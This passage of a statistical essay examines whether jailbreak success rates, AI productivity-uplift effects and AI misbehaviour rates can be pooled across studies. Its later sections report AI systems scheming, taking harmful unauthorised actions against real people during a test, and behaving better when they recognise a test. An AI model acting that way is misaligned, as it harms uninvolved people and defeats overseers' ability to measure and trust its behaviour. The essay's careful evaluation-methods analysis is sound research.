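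This disagreement matters for the published literature because many studies used the weakest kind of judge. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies from 2022 onwards and found that keyword judges were the most common. On the paper's own set of attacks, one keyword judge almost reversed the ranking given by its preferred scoring method.

That method gives the judge a checklist for each request, with an average of 4.3 items that a truly harmful answer would contain. The score is the share of items present. Earlier work reported success rates above 90% for some of the attacks, but the best one reached only about 30% on this benchmark. Part of the drop comes from the new definition of success, since a response with half of the items now scores 0.5 instead of counting as a full success. The requests and target models were also different. The drop from 90%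 to 30% therefore doesn't measure how much the old judges exaggerated.

The checklist did make judges agree more. When three different language models scored the same responses, the variance between them was 0.0077, about 82% lower than the 0.043 to 0.045 for three established methods. The headline figure, a reduction of at least 76%, comes from a comparison with one component of an established method. This helps meta-analysts because rates from two studies with different judge models would be closer to a common scale. Huang, Wang and colleagues also had two experts label 700 cases, to check whether the judges were correct as well as consistent. The language models agreed with the experts in 89% to 97% of cases, and the experts agreed with each other in 93%.

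Even a single judge can give different verdicts on the same response. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked judges for ten verdicts instead of one and counted a success only if all ten were "harmful". Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they set the judge's temperature to zero, the verdicts no longer varied and the drop disappeared. In the most extreme case under the ten-verdict rule, raising the judge's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the measured rate from 86% to 32%.

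Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that rates based on a single verdict are biased upwards, but the arithmetic shows only that the ten-verdict rule measures something stricter, just as the best of 100 attempts measures something more lenient. A response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time passes ten verdicts in a row only 35% of the time. Their evaluation set also had only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict could move a rate by ten points. Reassuringly, the order of the attacks didn't change, so repeating one judge's verdict seems to distort comparisons much less than replacing the judge.

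### Comparisons in one harness

One remedy is to test every model in the same harness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues ran 11 attacks against four Llama and eight GPT models, using a single judge. Success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a model family. Because the judge and requests were the same for every model, this trend is better evidence than a comparison of separately published rates.

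A jailbreak success rate can be low because the model refuses or because it isn't competent enough to comply. Some small models had lower rates than large ones because they failed to follow the attack's complicated instructions and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. If the next generation becomes both more competent and better at refusing, the first change raises the success rate and the second lowers it. Two generations with the same rate could therefore be unsafe in very different ways. Researchers could distinguish the causes by reporting refusals and failed answers separately.

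Huang, Zhang and colleagues validated the judge on responses from GPT-4o mini, where it was right 95% of the time, and then applied it to 12 models. If it makes different errors on the newer models, part of the trend could also come from the judge, as in the example with 46% and 60%.

A common harness also has to contain some attacker, and a fixed attacker becomes weaker relative to each new generation. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, measured this with more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. Each pair had up to 25 attempts on each of 50 requests, and they kept the result of the most successful of four attacks. They represented capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning, and defined the gap between attacker score $a$ and target score $t$ as

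$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For each target, they fitted the log odds of success as a linear function of $\delta$. The median line had a slope of 1.73 and an intercept of −0.79. According to this line, an attacker with a score of 62% succeeds on about 31% of requests against a target with the same score, and on about 9% against a target at 80%. If the attacker improves to 80% and the target stays at 62%, the rate rises to 68%.

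A model snapshot therefore has no permanent success rate. A team that tests an old model with this year's attacker may well find a higher rate than the model's developers did at release, even though the model has not changed. Falling rates across new models may also partly reflect an attacker that nobody has updated.

Four early Llama models (three versions of Llama 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3) were much more robust than their capability suggested, while later Llama models followed the general trend. Panfilov and colleagues suspect differences in safety training, including Llama 2's tendency to refuse even innocent requests. Excluding these four models, they reported that target capability explains 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target. Capability is a useful predictor for most of the 29 targets, but it doesn't measure how much effort a developer put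 into safety. This is one of several problems with regressions on capability or date.

Newer models are not always more robust. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) found that the newest of three Anthropic models had the highest jailbreak success rate on the matched tests, at 8.19%, compared with 5.76% and 2.72% for the other two. A different attacker model tested the newest one, however.

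Researchers who share a harness may still choose unequal budgets. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) runs attacks from many papers in one system but keeps each paper's own configuration to reproduce the attacks faithfully. It therefore reports the number of tokens used alongside the success rate. These results can be used to check whether an attack works as its inventors claimed, but a difference in success rate between two attacks also reflects any difference in their budgets.

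### Which contrasts could be pooled?

Raw success rates from separate studies are poor candidates for pooling. Their average would describe a mixture of protocols that nobody chose on purpose.

Pooling the difference between two models tested under the same protocol is more promising, because some of the protocol's peculiarities cancel out. If the judge has the same error rates on both models, the formula above implies that the measured difference for single attempts is the true difference multiplied by (TPR − FPR). The measured difference is therefore smaller than the true one, but it has the same sign as long as the judge is better than chance.

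The number of attempts cancels less easily. Take two models with success chances of 5% and 1% per attempt. The log odds ratio between them is 1.65 after one attempt and 4.57 after a hundred, so studies with different budgets would disagree even about this contrast. A different transformation, the complementary log-log, solves the problem in the ideal case:

$$\ln(-\ln(1-P_K)) = \ln K + \ln(-\ln(1-p))$$

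Allowing $K$ attempts adds $\ln K$ to both models' values, so the difference between them is 1.63 for any $K$. This holds only if attempts are independent and requests are equally difficult, which the experiments of Chouldechova and colleagues contradict. Pooling differences from studies that allowed the same number of attempts is safer.

The attack does not cancel out at all. The results of He and colleagues allow a direct check, since they ran the same 11 attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and on the more robust of two open gpt-oss models from OpenAI. Here are four of the 11, each with the same number of attempts on both models:

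| Class of attack | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 84.5% | 76.5% | −0.52 |
| Repeated sampling | 96.0% | 71.0% | −2.28 |
| Model-driven, first example | 91.5% | 22.5% | −3.61 |
| Model-driven, second example | 99.0% | 97.0% | −1.12 |

All 11 attacks succeeded less often against gpt-oss, but the size of the contrast varied. With 200 requests per cell, sampling error can't explain the gap between −0.52 and −3.61. An analyst could reasonably pool this contrast across studies that used the same attack, budget and requests, and a judge validated on both models. Studies of different pairs of models would also need some models in common to link them. Pooling across attacks requires at least a prediction interval.

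Differences in success rate between attacks are even less stable across models. After 100 calls, repeated sampling had a higher success rate than the first model-driven attack on gpt-oss (71.0% vs. 22.5%) but a lower one on GPT-4o (54.5% vs. 85.0%). Averaging these two differences would hide that the better attack depends on the target model.

Even a well-estimated average over attacks may be the wrong measure of security, because an attacker can choose the method that works best. The average success rate of the 11 attacks was 82% on Llama 3.1 8B and 39% on gpt-oss, but the best of the 11 succeeded on 99% and 97% of requests, respectively.

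## Can measured gains from AI assistance be pooled?

A jailbreak success rate describes how a model responds to an attacker. Uplift is a difference between two groups of people, so it depends on a second quantity that can also change from year to year:

$$\text{uplift}_t = A_t - B_t$$

Here $A_t$ is what people achieve on average with the AI available in year $t$, and $B_t$ is what similar people achieve without it. New models change $A_t$. Trials with software developers show that $B_t$ can change too, because some developers now refuse to work without AI and those who still agree to aren't typical.

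### Sixteen effects on programming productivity

*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 effects from 14 studies that compared programming with and without AI. Seven of the studies were in laboratories, four on open-source projects and three in companies. The random-effects average was 0.33 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.58. The between-study variance $\tau^2$ was 0.22 and the reported $I^2$ was 99%.

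Maier and colleagues describe their confidence intervals as the expected range of true effects, but that description belongs to a prediction interval. With 16 effects and a standard error of 0.13, the prediction interval is

$$0.33 \pm 2.13\sqrt{0.22 + 0.13^2} = 0.33 \pm 1.04$$

or about −0.7 to 1.4. For a firm that is adopting a coding tool now, this covers everything from a serious loss of productivity to an enormous gain. The same calculation implies a 25% chance that the true effect in a new setting is negative. Even this assumes that the firm's tool and developers come from the same population as the ones in the studies.

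Maier and colleagues provide an estimate for companies, which is more useful to a firm than one pooled across settings. In their meta-regression on study setting, the average effect was 0.73 in laboratories, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Setting accounted for about 36% of the heterogeneity, leaving a $\tau^2$ of roughly 0.14. The p-value for companies (0.448) implies a standard error of about 0.25. Combined with the remaining heterogeneity, this gives a prediction interval for a new company of about −0.8 to 1.2, which has a different centre from the interval for all settings but is hardly narrower.

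The moderator "setting" is also hard to interpret. According to the paper's list of studies, all seven laboratory effects measure the time to finish a task, while seven of the nine other effects count output, such as commits (saved changes to the code). Maier and colleagues also rated all seven laboratory effects at high risk of bias. The six effects with a lower risk, all from outside the laboratory, averaged only 0.08. The gap between 0.73 and the other two averages could therefore come from easier tasks, a different outcome measure, weaker methods or a mixture of these.

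Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects. Egger's test, which checks whether effect sizes increase with their standard errors, gave a z-value of 4.52, far larger than chance would be likely to produce. This pattern can arise when researchers leave small, disappointing studies unpublished. A second method, trim-and-fill, estimates how many such studies are missing, and its estimate was zero. Maier and colleagues therefore suggest that the pattern may reflect real differences between studies. That is plausible, but the pattern still weakens the case for using the prediction interval, which Deeks and colleagues recommend only when small and large studies give similar results.

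The published figures contain another sign of the same problem. The $Q$ statistic was 206, so the usual formula gives an $I^2$ of (206 − 15) / 206, or 93%, rather than the reported 99%. The two differ because Maier and colleagues estimated $\tau^2$ by restricted maximum likelihood. Their figures imply that the simpler estimate based on $Q$ would be about 0.03 instead of 0.22. $Q$ gives most weight to precise studies, and apparently these agree with each other much more closely than the imprecise ones. If so, a single $\tau^2$ for all 16 effects is too large for the precise studies, and the interval for companies may be too wide.

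The paper's second synthesis, of 11 effects on learning to program, has a more obvious problem because it combines two different outcomes. The average gain in exam performance was 0.14, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47. Where students could use AI during the exam, the average was 0.76, which measures how well they do with the tool. Where they could not, it was −0.06, which measures what they learned from using it. A teacher could act on either of these averages, but the pooled 0.14 measures neither outcome.

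### Does a flat cumulative average mean that better models don't help?

Maier and colleagues also added the productivity studies one at a time in order of publication year. The pooled estimate remained stable and ended at 0.33, although AI models improved greatly over that period. They infer that the main driver of productivity gains may be neither model capability nor users' skill with AI.

A cumulative average responds slowly even to a steady trend, so its stability is weak evidence. The studies also changed in other ways. The following table sorts the 16 effects by the publication years in the paper's reference list. The last column shows the average we would expect if every effect equalled the average for its setting.

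| Published | Laboratory | Company | Open source | Average expected from setting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 2024 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2025 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.19 |

Research moved out of the laboratory as the models improved. If the models had made no difference, the change of setting alone should have lowered the average. The average could therefore have stayed stable because better models raised the effect within each setting. The table can't show that this happened, since the averages for the three settings come from the same 16 effects.

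Publication year is also a poor substitute for model generation. Eight of the 16 effects come from tools that the paper lists under GPT-3 or its programming descendant Codex, and one of those studies is from 2025. Five have no model listed. Only three involve an identified newer model (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet), so there is very little data for testing the inference Maier and colleagues make. They had planned to include the base model as a moderator, but dropped it because the descriptions varied too much and several studies didn't report the exact model.

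Two of the pooled studies show how badly the comparison can go wrong. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a simple web server in a laboratory trial, and those using Copilot, then based on Codex, were 56% faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), developers worked on their own projects, mostly using Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and were slower with AI than without it. A regression on model date using only these two studies would make newer models look harmful. Becker and colleagues point out that the web server was an unusually basic task and probably similar to a lot of the model's training data.

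So the inference about capability may be true, but this analysis gives hardly any support for it.

### Seventeen per cent, or seven

Coupé and Wu (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity*, covered a much wider range of work, including customer support, legal analysis and advertising. They collected 45 studies and could express the effect as a percentage change in productivity for 41 of them. Many studies reported several outcomes, so the analysis contains 1,161 estimates. Their preferred average is a gain of about 17%.

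The average depends heavily on how they weight the estimates:

| Method | Average gain |
|---|---|
| Every estimate counts equally | 26.2% |
| Common effect | 1.5% |
| Random effects | 18.9% |
| Three-level model | 20.4% |
| Three-level model with correlated errors | 16.7% |

The common-effect model gives most of the weight to a few very precise estimates close to zero. The three-level models account for the tendency of estimates from the same study to resemble each other, and the last version also allows their sampling errors to be correlated. Coupé and Wu prefer this version because it has the lowest Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how well a model fits, with a penalty for complexity. Since $I^2$ is 99.9%, none of the five averages is a good guide to what a particular workplace will experience.

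Coupé and Wu then tried to correct for publication bias by regressing the estimates on their standard errors. The intercept, which is the predicted effect in a study with no sampling error, was only 7.4%. It went back up to 16.7% when they used the squared standard error instead. The convention is to report the squared version if the first regression finds an effect different from zero. Coupé and Wu follow it and conclude that publication bias isn't a major factor.

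That conclusion looks too confident. In the first regression, the coefficient on the standard error was 1.51, more than five times its standard error. The AIC, which was used to choose the three-level model, also favours the first regression over the second (−71.2 against 10.1). Both 7% and 17% are defensible, so the choice of correction can more than double the estimate.

The choice matters because economists use such averages in further estimates. Coupé and Wu cite Daron Acemoglu, who multiplied an average gain of 27% from two studies by 0.57, labour's share of costs in the affected tasks, to estimate overall cost savings of about 15%. The same calculation gives savings of 10% if the average gain is 16.7%, and 4% if it is 7.4%.

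Coupé and Wu's comparison of ChatGPT studies with studies of other tools doesn't separate model generations, because OpenAI has changed the model behind ChatGPT several times. The difference between the two groups was small and could easily be due to chance. Coupé and Wu describe their work as a review of the early studies, and say that if the tools keep improving, they might need to do much less of the work on a future update themselves.

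### Three trials of one tool

*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled three experiments that were much more alike. Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer each gave randomly selected developers access to Copilot before the others. All three experiments ran between September 2022 and December 2023, when Copilot mainly completed code as the developer typed. The main outcome was the number of pull requests per week. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code and roughly corresponds to one finished piece of work.

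| Company | Experiment | Gain in pull requests | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sep 2022 – Apr 2023 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 64% |
| Accenture | Jul – Dec 2023 | 17.9% | 18.7 | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | Sep – Oct 2023 | 54.0% | 42.6 | 6% |
| Combined | | 26.1% | 10.3 | |

The combined analysis covers 4,867 developers, but its 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 6% to 46%. The interval is wide partly because output varies a lot from week to week, and partly because many developers with access didn't use Copilot. At Microsoft, only 8.5% of those with access signed up in the first two weeks.

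Cui and colleagues used random assignment as an instrumental variable to estimate the gain for developers who adopt Copilot. In its simplest form, this method divides the effect of access on output by the effect of access on adoption. If access raised average output by 5% and adoption by 20 percentage points, the gain per adopter would be 25%. The division magnifies the standard error, which is why the interval is so wide even with thousands of developers.

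For these three results, $Q$ is 0.63, which is below $k-1 = 2$, so $I^2$ is 0%. This isn't much evidence that the three companies had the same gain, because the standard errors are so large that even a true difference between 18% and 54% would probably go unnoticed. A fourth experiment, at Accenture, collapsed when a layoff affected 42% of its participants. Its estimate was −39%, with a standard error of 37, and including it lowers the combined gain to 21%.

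The case for pooling is still much better for these Copilot experiments than for the wider syntheses. The tool and the outcome were the same, and the average clearly describes what happened to developers who adopted the Copilot of 2022–2023 because their employer gave them access. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that Copilot may have improved during the experiments. Their method puts more weight on periods when adoption differed most between the groups, such as March 2023 at Microsoft. If the gain changed over time, the estimate reflects Copilot in those periods more than in others.

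The Microsoft results also show a weakness in standardised mean differences, which make the same percentage gain look smaller when output varies more. Copilot increased commits there by an estimated 18%, or 1.7 a week from an average of 9.43. The standard deviation was 14.86, so the effect is only 0.12 standard deviations. In a laboratory where everyone does the same task and the standard deviation is, say, half the mean, an 18% change would be 0.37 standard deviations. Part of the gap between laboratories and companies in Maier and colleagues' analysis may therefore come from the greater variation in real work.

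Microsoft ended its trial early because AI assistants had become better known and developers in the control group wanted one too. Cui and colleagues could still use the data because adoption in the two groups differed for a while. Two years later, a similar reluctance to work without AI caused much bigger problems.

### When developers refuse to work without AI

Becker and colleagues work at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. For their 2025 trial, they recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real tasks from those projects, 246 in total, and a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether they could use AI. The outcome was the percentage change in completion time:

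$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterward they still believed it had saved them 20%. The paper notes that later models might speed up developers in the same setting.

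In August 2025, METR began a second experiment. It included ten developers from the first experiment and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

METR advises against taking its new results at face value, because the developers and tasks in the experiment are no longer representative. That is a reason not to pool them with the first trial, or to credit the models with the whole change from 19% slower to 18% faster. Pooling all three results on a log scale, with standard errors worked out from the published intervals, gives a common-effect average slowdown of about 2%, with an interval from 7% faster to 12% slower.

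Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

Withholding tasks from a trial can hide some or all of a new model's improvement. Suppose an old model saves 20% of the time on every task, while its successor saves 60% on half of the tasks and 20% on the rest. If all tasks would take equally long without AI, the true average saving has doubled to 40%. But if developers withhold half of the tasks on which the new model is most useful, the trial will find a saving of 33%. If they withhold all of them, it will find 20%, the same as for the old model. Developers also have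 a stronger incentive to withhold these tasks as models improve.

Randomisation doesn't prevent this, because developers choose which tasks to submit before the tasks are randomly assigned. The comparison between the two conditions is still fair for the submitted tasks, but the population of tasks changes between experiments. A larger sample wouldn't help, and neither would a random-effects model, which would count the change in population as part of $\tau^2$.

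Problems also arose after tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one completed none of those tasks. Others ran AI agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to tell how long a task took. METR believes the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the new data only very weak evidence about how much larger.

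The proposed remedies all have drawbacks. Giving every developer the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but it would also bring back the artificial tasks that the first trial was meant to avoid. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would make them less selective about tasks, but more developers would refuse to take part. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to comply. Any of these changes would also make the next result harder to compare with the last one, because an analyst could mistake the effect of a new design for the effect of a better model.

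Comparing AI use with a no-AI control group is becoming less relevant. If most developers already use AI, a company wants to know how much a new model improves on the old one. Experiments that include several models, such as Ali Merali's translation trial with thirteen, can measure that difference directly.

### One biology trial with models from 2025

For some kinds of uplift, there is hardly anything to pool. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory skills that could also be misused to produce a virus. They describe it as the largest randomised trial of its kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks. Half could use the internet with AI blocked, and the other half could also use the leading models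 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally restrict dangerous answers.

The primary endpoint was completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI achieved it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned the trial around success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the low rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is therefore compatible with no benefit, a moderate benefit, or some harm.

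To extract more information, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to all the tasks after the fact. The model used partial pooling, so each task's estimate also drew on the others. It predicted that AI access would multiply the success rate on a typical new task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The match with the upper limit above is a coincidence.)

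The paper calls this an out-of-sample estimate, which is correct for tasks and participants. The statistical model estimates how much the effect varies between tasks, so it can be used to predict the effect for another task. It can't estimate how much the effect varies between AI model generations, because the trial didn't compare any. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the final weeks, but participants could switch freely between models, so nobody can isolate their contribution.

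Applying the result to current models therefore requires an assumption from outside the trial. On a log scale,

$$\ln R_{\text{new}} = \ln R_{\text{2025}} + \delta$$

where $R$ is the ratio of success rates and $\delta$ is the change since the trial. Suppose an analyst expects no change on average but thinks that newer models could plausibly double the ratio or halve it. If we treat that as a 95% range, the interval widens from 0.74–2.62 to about 0.55–3.6. An analyst who expects newer models to be more helpful would move the whole interval upwards as well. The trial can't tell us which assumption is right, and the upper limit of 2.62 shouldn't reassure anyone about a model released since. Hong and colleagues themselves warn that their results may be unsuitable as a worst-case estimate of the risk from frontier models.

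The result would be of little use as a lower limit on how much newer models help. Its interval extends below 1, so the trial hasn't established that the 2025 models helped at all. Using it as a lower limit also assumes that newer models will help at least as much as older ones, which is plausible if the safeguards, training and users stay the same.

The trial's observations about why AI didn't help more may hold true for longer than its average result. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. If beginners learn manual techniques best by watching someone, a model that writes better text may not change much. But the models also often gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the tasks, and a new generation could remove that obstacle. Since the researchers recorded the participants' conversations, they could put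 the same questions to a current model under controlled access and count the errors. This would show whether one of the reasons for the 2025 result still applies, much faster than another eight-week trial, though it wouldn't measure uplift.

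## Can rates of misbehaviour be pooled?

Misbehaviour tests measure how often a model deceives its users, sabotages their work, exceeds its permissions or does something similar without being asked. As in jailbreak studies, the result is a percentage that depends on the judge and the number of attempts. But here researchers have to invent the situations in which a model might misbehave, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

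### A rate belongs to a set of scenarios

Let $p_s$ be the chance that a model misbehaves in situation $s$, and $w_s$ the share of cases in which that situation occurs. The overall rate is

$$r = \sum_s w_s\,p_s$$

Researchers choose the mix of cases in a test, while the mix in ordinary use depends on what people do with the model. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of cases where it can't finish its task honestly, and in 0.1% of all others. A test that contains only the first kind of case will give a rate of 40%, and a test with equal numbers of both will give 20%. If one case in a thousand is of the first kind in real use, the rate there is 0.14%. Each figure is correct for its own mix, but pooling the two tests with equal weight gives 30%, more than 200 times the rate in real use.

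Researchers have good reason to use provocative scenarios, since rare behaviour would otherwise require enormous tests. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) summarises the objections to such tests for scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of a model's developers or users. Some scenarios are too simple to resemble real work. Others encourage the model to play an evil AI, so they may show what it can do rather than what it tends to do. We can't use a rate from such a test to estimate how common the behaviour is in real use.

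The usual standard error ignores the choice of scenarios. If a test has ten scenarios with 100 runs each, and the model always misbehaves in three and never in the other seven, the rate is 30%. If we treat the 1,000 runs as independent, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points. If we treat the ten scenarios as a random sample of possible situations, the standard error is about 14 points. Even that understates the uncertainty, because researchers don't choose their scenarios at random.

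A single detail of a scenario can greatly change how often a model misbehaves. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was measuring the cyber skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model took harmful, unauthorised action against real people outside the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model with a simulated internet, from a summary of its work just before the incident. They edited the summary to make it clearer that the people were real and uninvolved. With 16 such edits, the model still went ahead in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to, the rate fell from 100% to 12% (3 of 25 runs).

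Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which they could behave similarly. They divided this behaviour into five increasingly serious stages and recorded how often each model reached the last one.

| Developer | Model | Runs that reached the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
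| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

In OpenAI's own test of unauthorised action, its two newest models ranked in the opposite order, with 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. The two tests used different scenarios and harnesses, so both results may be right. But pooling the difference between Sol and Astra would average a large improvement with a large deterioration.

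### Averages of extreme rates

Half of the rates in the table are 1% or lower, and the highest is 60%. Their simple average is 13.5%, which isn't close to the rate of any of the eight models. Averaging on the log-odds scale and converting back gives 2.7%, assuming 300 runs per model and the usual correction of 0.5 for the two zeros.

A prediction interval doesn't help much either. With equal weights and all of the scatter treated as true variation between models, it runs from about 0.004% to 95%. The interval correctly shows that we can predict almost nothing about a ninth model from the results of these eight, but that is clear without a meta-analysis.

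Two models can also have misbehaviour rates of zero for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 stopped short, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning was that the action would be harmful or outside its task. For GPT-5.5, the main reason was a practical obstacle. A more capable successor might overcome that obstacle, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring. GPT-5.5 also sometimes prepared the harmful action without carrying it out, which Opus 5.5 never did. If Järviniemi and colleagues had counted preparation as misbehaviour, the two models would have had different rates.

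### Evaluation awareness as a growing measurement error

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured rate is a mixture of two rates:

$$m = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Here $q$ is the share of test cases the model recognises, $a$ is its misbehaviour rate in those cases, and $b$ is its rate in the others. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the cases it recognises and 30% of those it doesn't. If it recognises 20% of cases, the measured rate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 30% = 25%. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80% of cases, the measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%.

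If neither model ever suspects a test in real use, both misbehave there 30% of the time. The older model's test result of 25% is then 5 points too low and the newer model's 10% is 20 points too low, so the error grows from one generation to the next. With 500 runs per model, the drop from 25% to 10% is a log odds ratio of −1.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A meta-analysis would treat this as strong evidence of improvement because it is six standard errors from zero, and more runs would only make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

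Models do sometimes suspect a test in real use, however. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found several reports of models in ordinary use whose written reasoning treated the conversation as a test. Let $q_T$ be the share of cases that a model takes for a test when it is in one, and $q_D$ the share when it is in real use. If $a$ and $b$ are the same in both settings, the error is

$$m_T - m_D = (q_T - q_D)(a-b)$$

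With $q_T$ at 80% and $q_D$ at 60%, the rate in real use is 15%, and the test result of 10% is only 5 points too low. The error depends on the difference between the two recognition rates, not on how high they are. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A strange, high-stakes task would make a model suspicious in real use too, so this suspicion needn't bias the result if the same tasks occur there equally often. An unrealistic file system or email inbox is a problem because it occurs only in the test.

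Researchers can't correct the rate just by measuring $q$. The easiest way to estimate $q$ is to count how often a model writes that it may be in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its new model, compares this count in safety tests with the count in real use. The levels were similar except in a jailbreak test. The report warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) adds that recognising a test, changing behaviour because of it, and internally representing the difference between tests and real use can vary partly independently. A measured $q$ may therefore include cases in which recognising the test didn't change the model's behaviour.

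### Why an overall score can't reveal the gap

Better behaviour could also lower the measured rate from 25% to 10%. Suppose the new model still recognises only 20% of test cases, but its misbehaviour rates fall to 2% in those cases and 12% in the others. The measured rate is then 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 12% = 10%. In real use, when it doesn't suspect a test, this model misbehaves 12% of the time, while the model that changed only in how often it recognises tests misbehaves 30% of the time, although both have the same test score.

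Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, prove a general version of this point. They define the evaluation differential as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

where $P_T$ is the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions and $P_D$ is the rate when the same tasks appear under conditions that resemble real use. The proof compares two imaginary models in an evaluation that gives equal weight to both kinds of condition. The first model always shows the behaviour in test-like conditions and never in the others. The second shows it half the time in both. Both have an average of 50%, but their differentials are 1 and 0, so nobody can calculate the differential from the average. Most published misbehaviour rates are even less informative about it, because researchers measured only $P_T$.

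They also give an example in which a developer wants to claim that a model schemes in at most 10% of cases in real use. The model schemes in 5% of test cases, which appears to support the claim. If other evidence indicates a differential of −20 points, the rate in real use is 5% + 20% = 25%, and the claim is false.

Some claims hold even when the differential is large. If a model sabotaged its task once in a test, it can do so under those conditions. A claim about how often it does so in real use is much weaker, and a claim that the rate is below some limit may be false. A test could provide an upper limit if its scenarios made misbehaviour more likely than it is in real use. Provocative scenarios make misbehaviour more likely, but evaluation awareness makes it less likely, so we need to know which effect is larger before we use a test result as a limit.

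There is experimental evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming. A model took more covert actions when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they introduced such reasoning. Training against scheming reduced covert actions but also made the model more aware of its situation, so part of the improvement may have come from awareness. The experiment doesn't establish how often the model would act covertly in real use, which differs from a test in many other ways.

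Evidence from inside models is harder to interpret. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of test recognition in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with under 1% of real conversations. In an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise tests much more often than they mention it. That is probably true, but the percentages come from different tests, and nobody measured how recognition affected behaviour in the two coding tests.

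### Did the newer models behave better than Mythos 5?

The AISI results look like rapid progress at Anthropic, with the rate of misbehaviour falling from 60% for Mythos 5 to between 0% and 1% for the three Anthropic models released after it. Järviniemi and colleagues checked how much of this drop could be due to models recognising the test. They searched each model's written reasoning for any suspicion that the task was an alignment test, and asked the models afterwards what the task was for. Mythos 5 raised the suspicion in only 2% of runs but correctly identified the task's purpose in 45% when asked. The newer Anthropic models did both much more often.

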